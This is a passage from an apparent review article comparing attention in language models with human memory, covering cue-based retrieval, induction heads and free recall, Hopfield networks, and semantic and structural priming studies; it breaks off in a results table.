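| Stick-breaking | gⱼ × (1 − gⱼ₊₁) × … × (1 − gᵢ₋₁) | Good matches in between |

ALiBi uses a fixed m for each head, whereas the Forgetting Transformer computes a separate f, between 0 and 1, from each token's vector. Because exp(log 0.5) is 0.5, a token with an f of 0.5 halves the share of every token before it, relative to the tokens after it. A token with an f close to 1 has almost no effect. One noun could therefore weaken earlier memories more than a dozen words like "the".

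Stick-breaking attention replaces the softmax with a process like breaking pieces off a stick. It turns each score into a fraction between 0 and 1, and each token, starting with the most recent, receives that fraction of the remaining attention. If the fractions for the two most recent tokens are 0.6 and 0.5, the most recent receives 0.6 of the attention, the one before it receives half of the remaining 0.4, and 0.2 is left for all earlier tokens. Machine-learning researchers designed all these variants to improve language models, and Bu and colleagues supplied the psychological interpretations.

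The researchers trained two sizes of model, one with two layers of four heads and the other with four layers of six. They trained on three datasets: collections of 10 million and 100 million words that approximate what children hear and read, and 2 billion tokens from the Pile, a large, mostly web-based English collection. This made six settings, and they trained each variant three times in each. For the N-gram variant, they set N to 2, 3 and 5. N limits how far back each layer can attend, but information can travel further across successive layers, so a two-layer model with N at 5 can still draw on the eight preceding tokens.

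The reading times came from six collections.

| Collection | Method | Readers | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Self-paced | 35 | 13 passages |
| Natural Stories | Self-paced | 181 | 10 stories |
| UCL | Self-paced | 117 | Separate sentences |
| Dundee | Eye tracking | 10 | 67 newspaper editorials |
| GECO | Eye tracking | 14 | A novel |
| Provo | Eye tracking | 84 | 55 short passages |

Bu and colleagues first predicted reading times from properties such as a word's length, frequency and position in the sentence. They then added the model's surprisal and measured how much the predictions improved.

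A content-sensitive variant came first in five of the six settings. The Forgetting Transformer did better than ALiBi in all six, and stick-breaking did better in four. But no variant was significantly better than ordinary attention in any setting, and the N-gram models were significantly worse in all of them. ALiBi, the method behind the 2025 result, beat ordinary attention only in two of the four-layer settings, and not significantly. The earlier gains from a recency bias therefore seem to depend on the size of the model and its training text.

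This is weak evidence for interference over decay, and it doesn't refute either theory. The limits could affect the result only by changing surprisal, so a model might retrieve words much as people do without predicting reading times any better. The models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better (the correlation between perplexity and fit was −0.92), so any limit that made prediction worse was at a disadvantage. Yoshida and colleagues avoided this problem by using attention itself as a predictor.

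Bu and colleagues also tried changing the limits during training. Some psychologists think children learn grammar well partly because their memory is limited at first. Gradually relaxing the limit in the Forgetting Transformer improved its performance on a grammar test, but its surprisal fitted adult reading times less well than the surprisal of the version with a constant limit.

### Induction heads

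Cue-based retrieval deals with working memory within a sentence. Other researchers compare transformers with episodic memory, which people use to recall particular experiences. Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that the transformer as a whole functions much like the hippocampus, a brain structure essential to episodic memory, and that transformers are poorly suited to working memory. A transformer has no separate systems for working and episodic memory, and the same kind of head looks up both the subject of a verb and a word from a list.

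The most detailed comparison concerns induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. After A B … A, they raise the probability of B. If a text contains the random words "pen lamp horse glass" and later "lamp" again, an induction head at the second "lamp" gives most of its attention weight to "horse", the word after the first "lamp", and copies it into the prediction.

This takes two heads in different layers, which can divide the work in two ways. In one, an early head records at each position which word came before it, so the position of "horse" now contains the information "comes after lamp". The later head's query at the second "lamp" matches that record. In the other, an early head at the second "lamp" finds the first "lamp" and copies its position. The later head then looks for the word one place further on. Both rely on matching a particular word, whereas people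 also tend to repeat sentence patterns with different words.

### The comparison with free recall

In free recall experiments, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another from nearby in the list, more often one that came after it than before it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with a standard explanation of this pattern, the context maintenance and retrieval model. That model grew out of the temporal context model (Howard and Kahana, 2002).

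Both models assume that people associate each word with a context that changes slowly as they study the list:

new context = ρ × old context + β × context associated with the current word

A larger β makes the context change faster, and ρ keeps the length of the context vector constant. In the simplest version, the context associated with a word is the word itself. If β is 0.6 and ρ is 0.8, the context after "pen lamp horse" contains 0.6 of "horse", 0.48 of "lamp" and 0.38 of "pen". Words close together in the list therefore have similar contexts. Recalling "lamp" brings back the context in which the person studied it, which cues its neighbours on both sides. The preference for later words arises because "lamp" becomes part of the context only after it appears, so it is in the contexts of "horse" and "glass" but not of "pen".

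Ji-An and colleagues showed that these steps can be written as two attention operations. In the first, the query is the current word, the keys are earlier words, and the values are their contexts. In the second, the query is the retrieved context, the keys are earlier contexts, and the values are the words that go with those contexts. This resembles the second kind of induction circuit, with context in place of position. Like the networks with fast weights, the memory model has no softmax at these steps. It also updates its context one word at a time, while a transformer can process all positions in parallel.

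To compare behaviour, they gave language models a random sequence twice and recorded each head's average score for words at different distances from the earlier occurrence. They then fitted four parameters of the memory model to each head's curve and measured the mean squared error. Across 12 language models, the average error for the strongest induction heads was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on how many heads they included. A bell curve with the same number of parameters had an error of about 1. The fitted values of β were in a similar range to those for people.

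The memory model is flexible, so a good fit is weaker evidence of human-like recall than it seems. The model also fitted a head that mainly attends to the earlier copy of the same word, unlike people moving on to the next item in free recall. Ji-An and colleagues also switched off the 10% of heads closest to the memory model. In most of the language models, this reduced the benefit of a longer context more than switching off random heads did. They point out that the heads may matter for some reason other than their resemblance to human memory.

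Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested what models predict rather than how their attention heads score words. They gave four families of models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one from the middle, and averaged the predictions over 5,000 orders to cancel out links in meaning between words. After recalling a word from a list, people are most likely to recall the word that came after it, less likely to recall the one before it, and less likely still to recall those two places away. Most of the models favoured only the next word and treated nearly all the others alike, while Llama showed hardly any preference.

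The two studies may disagree partly because Ji-An and colleagues fitted the scores from before the softmax. Scores of 6, 3 and 2 fall off gradually, but the softmax turns them into weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A head can therefore have a graded, human-looking curve of scores and still retrieve almost only one word.

Bajaj and colleagues confirmed that induction heads matter for reproducing a list in order. After seeing examples of the task, Llama 3.1 8B had a 0.98 probability of following one letter with the correct next one. Switching off 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while switching off 50 other heads lowered it only to 0.90.

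### Remembering when something happened

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) moved from word lists to a whole novel, Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. They recruited 97 people who had finished it within the past 30 days, showed them pairs of 50-word passages, and asked which came first. Two Llama 3.1 models answered the same question with the full novel in their context. People and models were close to chance when the passages were near each other and did better as the distance grew. The smaller model's accuracy did not differ significantly from people's at any distance.

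People could answer by reconstructing the plot, so the researchers tested whether the models did the same by shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences. The models did about as well as before, so they were not relying mainly on the plot. Having people read a shuffled novel was not feasible, so nobody knows whether they could have answered too.

In each model, one head in particular retrieved information about where a passage had first appeared when the model read it again in the question. A single direction in the head's output carried most of this information. Removing that direction lowered accuracy by 10% to 15%, to nearly chance. In the smaller model, making it 1.75 times as strong raised accuracy by up to 9%. This resembles the context model of human memory, in which encountering an item brings back information about when it occurred. Researchers still dispute the mechanism in people,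 so the experiment shows only that this method can produce the human pattern.

The resemblance to the context model may be closer in the recurrent translation networks that first used attention. Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, match the two part by part. A recurrent network's running summary changes with each word, as the context does, and attention brings back earlier summaries just as recalling a word brings back its context. When they trained such a network to recall as many words as possible, it learned the strategy that is optimal in the context model. Engineers developed these networks to translate well, while psychologists developed the context model to fit human data, so Salvatore and Zhang suggest that using context in this way serves to improve retrieval.

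### Hopfield networks

Attention also has a mathematical link to memory that does not depend on data from people. A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982, stores a set of patterns and recovers a complete one from a partial or noisy cue. Ramsauer and colleagues showed in 2020 that a modern version of this network uses the same calculation as attention. Call the stored patterns x₁, x₂ and so on, and the network's current state z. Each step replaces the state with a weighted sum of the patterns:

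new z = sum over i of pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ = softmax(λ xᵢ·z)

The number λ controls how sharply the network chooses between patterns. The rule comes from an energy function that the network lowers at each step:

E = −(1/λ) log(sum over i of exp(λ xᵢ·z)) + ½ z·z

The slope of E with respect to z is z minus the weighted sum of patterns. When z equals that sum, the slope is zero and the network stops changing.

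Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the noisy cue is (0.8, 0.3), and λ is 5. The scores are 4 and 1.5, so the new state is (0.92, 0.08). Another step gives (0.99, 0.01), which is almost the first pattern. With a λ of 0.5, the first step gives (0.56, 0.44), a blend of both. Patterns that are hard to tell apart also produce a blend, which is a simple form of the interference that cue-based retrieval predicts.

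This rule becomes attention when z is the query, the patterns are the keys, and λ is 1/√d, except that the head applies the weights to the values instead of the keys and takes only one step. Attention is therefore a form of associative memory in a precise sense. The equivalence holds for any softmax attention, whatever the network has learned, so it can't show that a trained model remembers the way people do.

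### Access to the whole context

The biggest difference is that in cue-based theories a stored item loses activation over time, while a standard transformer keeps the key and value of every token in its context unchanged. The transformer can therefore, in principle, retrieve the first word as exactly as the last.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. People could repeat 6.88 digits in order on average. All the models repeated 20, the longest sequence in the test, and were close to perfect on the other tasks too. Telling the models to imitate a person with limited memory made little consistent difference.

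Restricting what the models could store worked better. Wang and colleagues had each model summarise the material in at most four short notes and then answer from the notes alone, because psychologists estimate that people can hold about four chunks of information in working memory. The models' scores became much more like people's, especially for lists of digits, but the models did not always forget the same things as people. A program around the model imposed the limit, and the model's attention heads could still access everything in the notes.

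Some human forgetting is a failure to retrieve a stored memory, as when a name on the tip of the tongue comes back later. A transformer can fail in a similar way if a query does not match the right key. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* describes work by Gershman and colleagues that models human forgetting as a failure to retrieve memories that are still intact.

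## Semantic priming in people and in language models

In semantic priming, an earlier word influences how people process a later one, even when the task gives them no reason to connect the two. This differs from cue-based retrieval, in which a reader looks back from the current word for an earlier one.

### From reaction time to probability

Meyer and Schvaneveldt measured priming in reaction times. In language models, researchers usually measure it as the drop in a target word's surprisal after a related prime. For example, if a model gave "pilot" a probability of 0.005 after "table" and 0.02 after "airplane", the word's surprisal would be −log₂(0.005) = 7.6 bits after "table" and −log₂(0.02) = 5.6 bits after "airplane", a drop of 2 bits. A rise in probability from 0.2 to 0.8 would also lower surprisal by 2 bits, because the drop depends on the ratio of the two probabilities.

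Surprisal often correlates with human reading times and with the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits its context poorly. But *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that researchers still debate the link. The tasks also differ, because a person making a lexical decision sees the target and only has to recognise it as a word, whereas a model has to predict it.

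### Related words in BERT

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, took their words from the Semantic Priming Project, a database of responses from 768 people. They used 2,112 sets of three words, each with a target ("pilot"), a related prime ("airplane") and an unrelated prime ("table"). They put each prime in front of a sentence with the target missing, as in "airplane. I wanted to become a ___", and calculated

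facilitation = surprisal of target after unrelated prime − surprisal of target after related prime

A positive result means that the related prime helped more than the unrelated one.

How much a prime can help depends on how tightly the sentence constrains the missing word. Many words could fill the gap in "He lost the ___ yesterday", but few besides "key" fit "She opened the door using a ___". Misra and colleagues measured this constraint as the probability of the most likely word without a prime, averaged over two sizes of BERT. They tested every target at ten levels of constraint and in a neutral sentence, "the last word of this sentence is ___".

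BERT showed clear priming, and the effect was largest in the neutral sentence, especially for synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category. It shrank as the sentences became more constraining. Some of that decline occurs because surprisal can't fall below zero. If a sentence already gives the target a probability of 0.8, the target's surprisal is only 0.32 bits, and no prime can lower it by more than that.

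Related primes sometimes made the target word less likely than unrelated primes did, and arithmetic does not explain why. In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", the larger BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the unrelated prime "meteorite". After the related prime "pork", "bacon" was not among the five most likely words, and the most likely was "eggs", at 0.20. Fewer than half of the targets in the most constraining sentences counted as primed when Misra and colleagues also required the related word to raise the target's probability above its level with no prime.

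Like BERT, people show less priming in constraining sentences, as Schwanenflugel and LaCount found in 1988. The harmful primes are harder to compare because BERT's probabilities must sum to 1, so "bacon" becomes less probable when other foods become more probable. A person who sees "bacon" on a screen can recognise it without first ruling out "eggs".

### GPT-3 and GPT-4o mini

Two later studies used the same database to test OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. Digutsch and Kosinski (2023), in *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, chose not to measure the probability of a target after a prime, because small details of the text affect it too much. GPT-3 gave "race" a probability about 40 times as high after "car-" as after "car" and a space. They used an OpenAI model that turns each word into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and measured how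 similar two words' vectors are by their cosine:

cosine = dot product of the two vectors / (length of one × length of the other)

This was 0.35 for "lime" and "lemon" and −0.03 for "tourist" and "lemon".

As in people, closely associated pairs scored highest, followed by weaker associates and then unrelated pairs. The type of prime accounted for 29% of the variation in GPT-3's scores but only 3% in people's, partly because human reaction times are noisy. GPT-3's scores were also high for antonyms and synonyms and low for words that often form a phrase, such as "mountain" and "top". People's scores differed much less between these types of pairs. Digutsch and Kosinski concluded that similarity of meaning matters more in GPT-3 than in people, and how often words occur together matters less.

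This conclusion is uncertain because the human scores were average response times for each pair, not the time saved compared with an unrelated prime. A long or rare target would therefore look weakly primed whatever word came before it. Among the ten pairs where GPT-3's score most exceeded people's, "extrovert" and "characteristic" each appear twice as the target. The ten pairs with the opposite pattern have targets like "leg", "top" and "yes". Word length and frequency probably explain some of the difference.

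Cosine similarity does not measure priming in the usual sense. The model processes each word separately, so no earlier word can affect a later one, and the score for "lime" and "lemon" is the same in either order. Digutsch and Kosinski instead compared how people and a model organise vocabulary, which may help to explain priming.

In *Semantic Priming in GPT*, Colombi and Strapparava (2025) gave GPT-4o mini 250 sentences with a missing word, each once with a related prime and once with an unrelated one, and asked it to supply the word. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities only for the model's answer and the 15 most likely alternatives, so the target word's probability was missing in 201 of the 500 trials. In the 127 sentences with both probabilities, targets were significantly more likely after related primes. When Colombi and Strapparava estimated the missing probabilities statistically,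 the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.088).

Colombi and Strapparava suggest that priming in the model is more fragile than in people. But the lost significance is weak evidence for this, because estimating missing values adds noise to the analysis, not to the model. They also raise the possibility that the values were not missing at random, in which case the estimates could have hidden a real effect. This seems likely, because a target usually went missing when the model gave it a low probability, and an estimate based on the likelier targets would tend to be too high. If related primes brought some targets into the list, these high estimates would hide part of the primes' effect. In some items, the related prime also fit the gap as well as the target did. In "The Ferrari finished six places … the Mercedes", the target was "above" and the related prime was "below", which could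 compete with the target, much as "pork" led BERT away from "bacon".

### Automatic priming and expectation

Human priming has more than one source, so even a reliable drop in a model's surprisal would not show that models and people share a mechanism. James Neely separated two of these sources in 1977 by giving people expectations that conflicted with the meanings of the words. He told participants to expect part of a building, such as "door", after the prime BODY. He varied the delay between the start of the prime and the start of the target, and compared response times with those after a neutral row of X's.

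| Word after BODY | Related in meaning | Expected | Delay of 250 ms | Delay of 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | Yes | No | Faster | Slower |
| door | No | Yes | No clear benefit | Faster |

At the short delay, participants responded faster to "heart" even though they had reason not to expect it. Psychologists attribute this to an automatic process, usually spreading activation. With more time, participants could act on the instruction, which helped them with "door" but slowed them down on "heart". *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* cites an estimate that people need about 300 milliseconds to form an expectation, though this probably varies between tasks.

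Neely later added a third process, which the University at Albany's page *James H. Neely* describes as a check made after the target appears. In a lexical decision, people may look back at the prime to see whether it is related to the target. *Revisiting novel word semantic priming* explains that if the two are related, the target must be a real word, so people can answer "yes" sooner. The check does not help people who only have to read the word aloud.

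A standard transformer has no direct counterpart to Neely's delay, because it does the same processing whether the next token arrives at once or an hour later. Lerner and Shriki (2014), in *Internally- and externally-driven network transitions*, modelled priming with a different kind of network that does have one, since its activity changes continuously. The network stores "dog" and "cat" as overlapping patterns. After settling into the pattern for a prime, it drifts to another, usually related pattern as its active connections weaken with use. If the target's pattern is already partly active, the network recognises the target sooner. The level of random noise controls how readily the network drifts, and the network learns from trial to trial which level gives the fastest responses. Lerner and Shriki use this adjustment to represent people's strategies.

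Researchers can vary the number of words between two stimuli given to a transformer. Ren and Wang (2026) did this in *Automatic or Controlled?*, using repeated words instead of related ones. They asked 15 models whether nouns named living or nonliving things. Some models were base models, trained mainly to predict text, and others had further training to follow instructions. Each target noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances, and the researchers measured how much repetition favoured the correct answer. Forty people did a shorter version with ten words.

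| | Effect of repetition | Effect of more words in between |
|---|---|---|
| 7 base models | Helped in all | None |
| 8 instruction-tuned models | Helped in most, harmed in two | Benefit faded in five |
| People | Faster, from 648 to 539 ms | Benefit faded |

Ren and Wang call the steady benefit in base models automatic and the fading benefit in instruction-tuned models controlled. However, the earlier answers were still in the context next to the repeated words. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, the benefit in base models fell to about 15% of its original size. Most of it therefore seems to come from looking up the previous answer, which something like an induction head could do. Switching off heads that retrieve earlier occurrences also sharply reduced the benefit, but only in base models. Looking up an earlier answer is not what Neely meant by automatic priming, and the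 number of intervening words measures distance in the text rather than time to think.

Layer depth may be a better stand-in for the delay. One could give a model Neely's instruction and use the logit lens to test whether "heart" gains probability in early layers before "door" overtakes it in later ones. Hu and colleagues found a similar sequence when a model recalled capitals, with a better-known city tending to lead before the correct one did, but they tested facts rather than related words.

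### Prediction without spreading activation

Language models might show priming because texts stay on topic. A page that mentions an airplane is more likely than most to mention a pilot, so any good predictor should raise the probability of "pilot" after "airplane". Even predictions from a table of how often words occur near each other would show this effect, though the table has no concepts for activation to spread between. We should therefore expect training on text to produce the drop in surprisal that Misra and colleagues measured, whatever the mechanism.

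Prediction may also explain some human effects. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) recorded people's brain activity as they read sentences such as "On his vacation, he got some much needed…", ending in "rest", "relaxation", "sun" or "airlines". Most people would expect "rest". Earlier studies had found a smaller N400 for words like "relaxation", which are related to the expected word, than for equally unexpected words like "sun". Michaelov and colleagues argue that differences in predictability can account for this effect too, although it had seemed to show that related meaning matters in addition to prediction. In their study, surprisal from GPT-3 explained the N400 better than the similarity between the final word's vector and those of the preceding words did.

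They also describe work by Coulson and others on pairs such as "tin" and "aluminum". The relation between the words reduced the N400 much more when people saw the pair alone than when they saw it in a sentence that made no sense. As in BERT, other information in a sentence can outweigh the link between two words.

Neely's "heart" result is harder to explain by prediction, since participants had been told to expect something else. A defender of prediction could answer that people's quick guesses draw on a lifetime of language, in which "body" often goes with "heart", and that the instruction takes longer to have an effect. On this view, the two explanations are compatible, because spreading activation could be one way people make predictions.

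The mechanism could also be simpler than spreading activation. Some psychologists explain priming by overlap between word meanings. "Dog" and "cat" share features such as fur, so processing one word already activates part of the other's meaning. Vectors in a language model can overlap in the same way. To find evidence of spreading, researchers would have to look inside a model for a concept that becomes active without appearing in the text and then affects later words.

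In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked models to list as many animals as they could. People doing this tend to name several from one group, such as farm animals, before switching to another, and the models did the same. The researchers then used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a middle layer which words the model is moving towards producing. In the four models they examined this way, category labels such as "water" became more active before the model switched to animals from that category, even though it had not written the label. Adding directions derived from these activations made the model more likely to switch to the chosen category.

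This resembles spreading activation, where a general concept becomes active and helps activate its members. It may equally be how a language model prepares to predict its next words. Before a model switched categories, labels for other categories also became somewhat more active, then dropped sharply when it named an animal from the new category. Leckie and colleagues studied lists that the models generated, not responses to a prime, so their result shows that this kind of mechanism is possible, but not that it causes the effect in BERT.

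### Priming by a newly trained text

In all these experiments the prime is in the model's context when it responds. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, use "priming" for a longer-lasting effect. They trained models on a text in which joy is associated with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, without that text in its context, one model completed "The color of polluted water is" with "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

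To study the effect, Sun and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro help generate 1,320 texts, a dataset they call Outlandish. Each text ends with one of 12 keywords, three each for colours, places, jobs and foods. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain facts through exaggerations and falsehoods to randomly shuffled words. In each run, the researchers inserted one text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. They then tested the model on unrelated openings with the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and calculated

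priming score = average over openings of (probability of keyword after training / probability before)

In an invented example, if the probability of "vermilion" rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 after one opening and from 0.001 to 0.02 after another, the ratios would be 100 and 20, and the score would be 60. The keyword would still be unlikely despite its high score. In some cases, though, the keyword replaced an answer that the model had previously given with high probability. Priming was much weaker when the opening was about a different theme from the text, such as countries after a text about colours.

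The best predictor of the score was the keyword's probability in its own text before training. Priming usually followed when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little priming when it was higher. The pattern also held among texts with the same keyword, so the rarity of a word like "vermilion" can't fully explain it. Three presentations of a text, with 20 batches between them, were enough to produce the pattern. Sun and colleagues found it in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

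The researchers don't know why surprising texts cause more priming. Learning a surprising text requires a larger change to the model, and that change might also affect its output in other contexts. In PaLM 2, priming did increase along with memorisation during the first five training steps, but in Gemma and Llama the two were not linked in this way.

To test whether surprise causes priming, the researchers rewrote the texts so that other words led up to the keyword. For example, one text claimed that ripe bananas are vermilion, and the new version called them "a bright red-orange color" before using the word "vermilion". This "stepping-stone" method made the keyword less surprising and reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. It worked better than reordering and rephrasing the text or adding consequences of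 its claims, so rewriting alone does not explain the improvement.

The other remedy leaves the text unchanged. After training, the researchers cancelled only the largest 8% of the changes to the model's parameters. In PaLM 2, this cut priming by a median of 96%, left memorisation largely intact and did not make the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Results for Gemma and Llama were similar, but it is still unclear why the method works.

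A prime in the context changes the vectors computed for that text, including the attention weights, but has no effect on a new conversation. Training changes the slow weights, which the model uses for every later text. Sun and colleagues also put the Outlandish texts in a prompt and told the model to accept them as true. In this setting, the link between a keyword's initial probability and priming was much weaker, though still visible for some keywords, such as "electrician". The effect of training is more like learning something and applying it too widely than like recognising "butter" sooner after "bread".

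### Habituation to repeated words

Repetition can also weaken a response, as when people and animals habituate to a stimulus that keeps returning. An exploratory test for habituation in the language model Qwen3-4B repeated "dog" 20 times in identical sentences and measured the strength of the feed-forward output. The output weakened in layers 10, 20 and 30, by more than 40% in layer 10. The decline was gone by layer 34, and in layer 35 repetition strengthened the output. Placing unrelated sentences between the repeats removed the decline in layers 10 and 20 but not in layer 30.

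The late increase makes sense for a model that predicts text, since a word that has appeared 20 times in a row is likely to appear again. The earlier decline is less certain, because the test covered only one model, one repeated word and five layers. Activity might also change with a token's position in the text, so a stronger test would compare the repeated word with 20 different words in the same positions.

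## Structural priming in people and in language models

Sentence patterns can prime one another, just as words can. Psychologists call this structural or syntactic priming. In the standard experiment, which the psychologist Kathryn Bock introduced in 1986, people take in a sentence and then describe a picture. They are more likely to use a prepositional sentence if the one they took in was also prepositional, such as "A dog brought a bone to a girl", than if it was a double-object sentence with much the same meaning, such as "A dog brought a girl a bone". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the effect remained when later experiments controlled for shared small words, intonation and meaning. Many psychologists take it as evidence that people represent sentence patterns separately from the words that fill them.

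Structural priming is a harder test for a language model than the priming of "pilot" by "airplane", because the prime and target sentences need not share any words or topic. Neither statistics about which words occur together nor an induction head that only copies a particular word could explain it.

### Two explanations of the human effect

In the transient activation theory, which Pickering and Branigan proposed in 1998, a pattern stays partly active briefly after a person uses or hears it, which makes it easier to use again. Chang, Dell and Bock proposed in 2006 that priming is a form of implicit learning, or learning without awareness. In their theory, people predict how sentences will continue and adjust their expectations slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. They propose that children learn grammar this way and that the same learning continues throughout adulthood.

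The two theories make different predictions about rare patterns. In English, "give" occurs more often in double-object sentences. Suppose a listener expects a double-object sentence after "give" with a probability of 0.7 and a prepositional one with a probability of 0.3, and corrects a tenth of each error:

change in expectation = 0.1 × (1 − expected probability of the pattern heard)

Hearing the double-object sentence changes the listener's expectation by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and hearing the prepositional one changes it by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The rarer pattern should therefore cause more priming. Psychologists have found this inverse frequency effect in people. Transient activation does not predict it, because the activation a sentence leaves behind does not depend on how often its verb occurs in that pattern. One could add a rule that surprising patterns become more active, but that would require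 a measure of surprise, which is very close to an error signal.

Both theories may be partly right. Priming is stronger when the two sentences share a verb, but this "lexical boost" fades quickly, as leftover activation should. Priming between sentences with different verbs can survive ten intervening sentences, which fits learning better. Coumel, Ushioda and Messenger (2026) point out in *Cross-structure variation in first and second language syntactic priming* that the mechanisms are still in dispute.

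### Measuring structural priming in a model

A language model can show structural priming without describing any pictures. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, compared the probability of the same target sentence after two primes that differ only in structure:

priming effect = log P(target after a prime with the same structure) − log P(target after a prime with the other structure)

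For the target "The professor sent the tea to the band", the prepositional prime might be "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and the double-object prime "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". If the target's probability were 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the first prime and 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the second, the effect would be the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. Such tiny probabilities are normal for whole sentences.

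The team generated about 1.3 million sentence pairs, including active and passive sentences. In the main set, the prime and target shared no nouns or verbs. The prepositional and double-object pairs shared no words at all, so "for" in the prime was paired with "to" in the target, and "a" with "the".

GPT-2 Large gave the target sentence a higher probability after the matching prime for 60.5% of active sentences, 81.0% of passive ones, 65.4% of prepositional ones and 72.1% of double-object ones. Without priming, these figures would be close to 50%. Only GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL showed priming for all four structures. In the small version of DialoGPT, a GPT-2 model with further training on conversations, passive primes raised the probability of active sentences more than active primes did. That model seems to respond to passive primes in general, not to whether the prime and target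 match.

Priming in GPT-2 Large depended more on meaning than it does in people. Nonsensical sentences prime people about as much as sensible ones do. When Sinclair and colleagues gave the model nonsensical primes like "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", priming weakened for passive and double-object sentences and disappeared for the other two structures. Priming in the model grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five, as it does in people with repeated exposure.

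### Shared words and rare patterns

*Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) calculates the priming effect separately for each word, because a score for a whole sentence can hide where the priming occurs. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" both begin with "The girl gave the". If a double-object prime makes those shared words more likely, this counts as priming for the double-object target and against it for the prepositional one, even though the sentences do not yet differ. These opposite scores made up about half of the total, so the paper also measures priming only from the point where the sentences diverge.

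In tests of GPT-2 Large and several newer models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, priming was stronger for double-object sentences, whereas in people it is usually stronger for prepositional ones. The inverse frequency effect, in which the less preferred pattern causes more priming, may explain this reversal. Some studies find that Americans use double-object sentences about twice as often as prepositional ones, but the models favoured the prepositional pattern for most verbs.

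In the models, too, primes with higher surprisal had larger effects. A verb that usually takes the prepositional pattern caused more priming when it appeared in a double-object sentence, and vice versa. These factors and word overlap accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in priming.

Shared words were the strongest predictor of priming. Repeating a noun raised the probability of that noun and hardly affected the rest of the sentence, so this part of the effect looks like simple repetition. Repeating the verb affected more of the sentence. After a double-object prime with the same verb, the models gave a higher probability that the next noun would refer to a person, which suggests that they were predicting a recipient there.

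Repeating small words such as "the" and "to" also strongly increased priming in the models, but structural priming in people does not depend on this repetition. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) reports that repeating the verb strengthened priming in people but repeating the subject did not, even when the experimenters reversed the usual order of subject and verb.

Jumelet and colleagues suggest that models could learn the inverse frequency effect from human writing. If people adapt more to surprising sentences, their texts will contain that pattern, and a model that predicts those texts well will reproduce it. On this view, a model could show the effect without computing any error of its own while reading the prime.

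### Testing for error-driven learning in context

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "sea → mer, dog → chien, bread →", a model may continue with "pain", the French word for bread. Some researchers have proposed that in-context learning works like gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting each parameter to reduce the error. Researchers can choose a transformer's parameters so that reading examples has the same effect as training on them, but other researchers have found that ordinary language models behave differently from gradient descent.

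Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, used structural priming to test a broader version of the idea. They defined in-context learning to include any tendency to continue in the style of earlier text, so a prime sentence counts as an example of the "task" of using its structure. If only error-driven learning produces the inverse frequency effect, a model that shows the effect in context must compute something like an error as it processes the text.

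They used 22 verbs and 92,400 prime-target pairs with no shared words. A second set of the same size replaced the recipients with pronouns, as in "bought him a coffee". The researchers measured a model's preference as

preference for prepositional = P(prepositional) / (P(prepositional) + P(double-object))

where both sentences have the same content. If the prepositional version is three times as likely, the preference is 0.75. Averaged over a verb's sentences without a prime, this figure gives the verb's bias.

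The test was whether the bias of the prime's verb affects the preference in the target. The more a verb favours the prepositional pattern, the less surprising a prepositional prime is, and the less it should push the model towards that pattern. A double-object prime with the same verb is more surprising, so it should push the model harder towards double objects. With either prime, a stronger prepositional bias in the prime's verb should go with a weaker preference for the prepositional target.

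Zhou and colleagues first confirmed that actual training produces this pattern. They trained GPT-2 Small on one prime sentence for ten passes and tested it without the prime in its context. Both slopes were negative, and the one for double-object primes was clearly below zero. In the main experiment, the models read the prime immediately before the target, and their parameters stayed the same. The table gives the slopes for sentences with pronouns. An asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero.

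| Model | After a prepositional prime | After a double-object prime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.011 | −0.007 |
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.013 | −0.026 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.011 | −0.037 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.020 | −0.086* |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | −0.012 | −0.095* |
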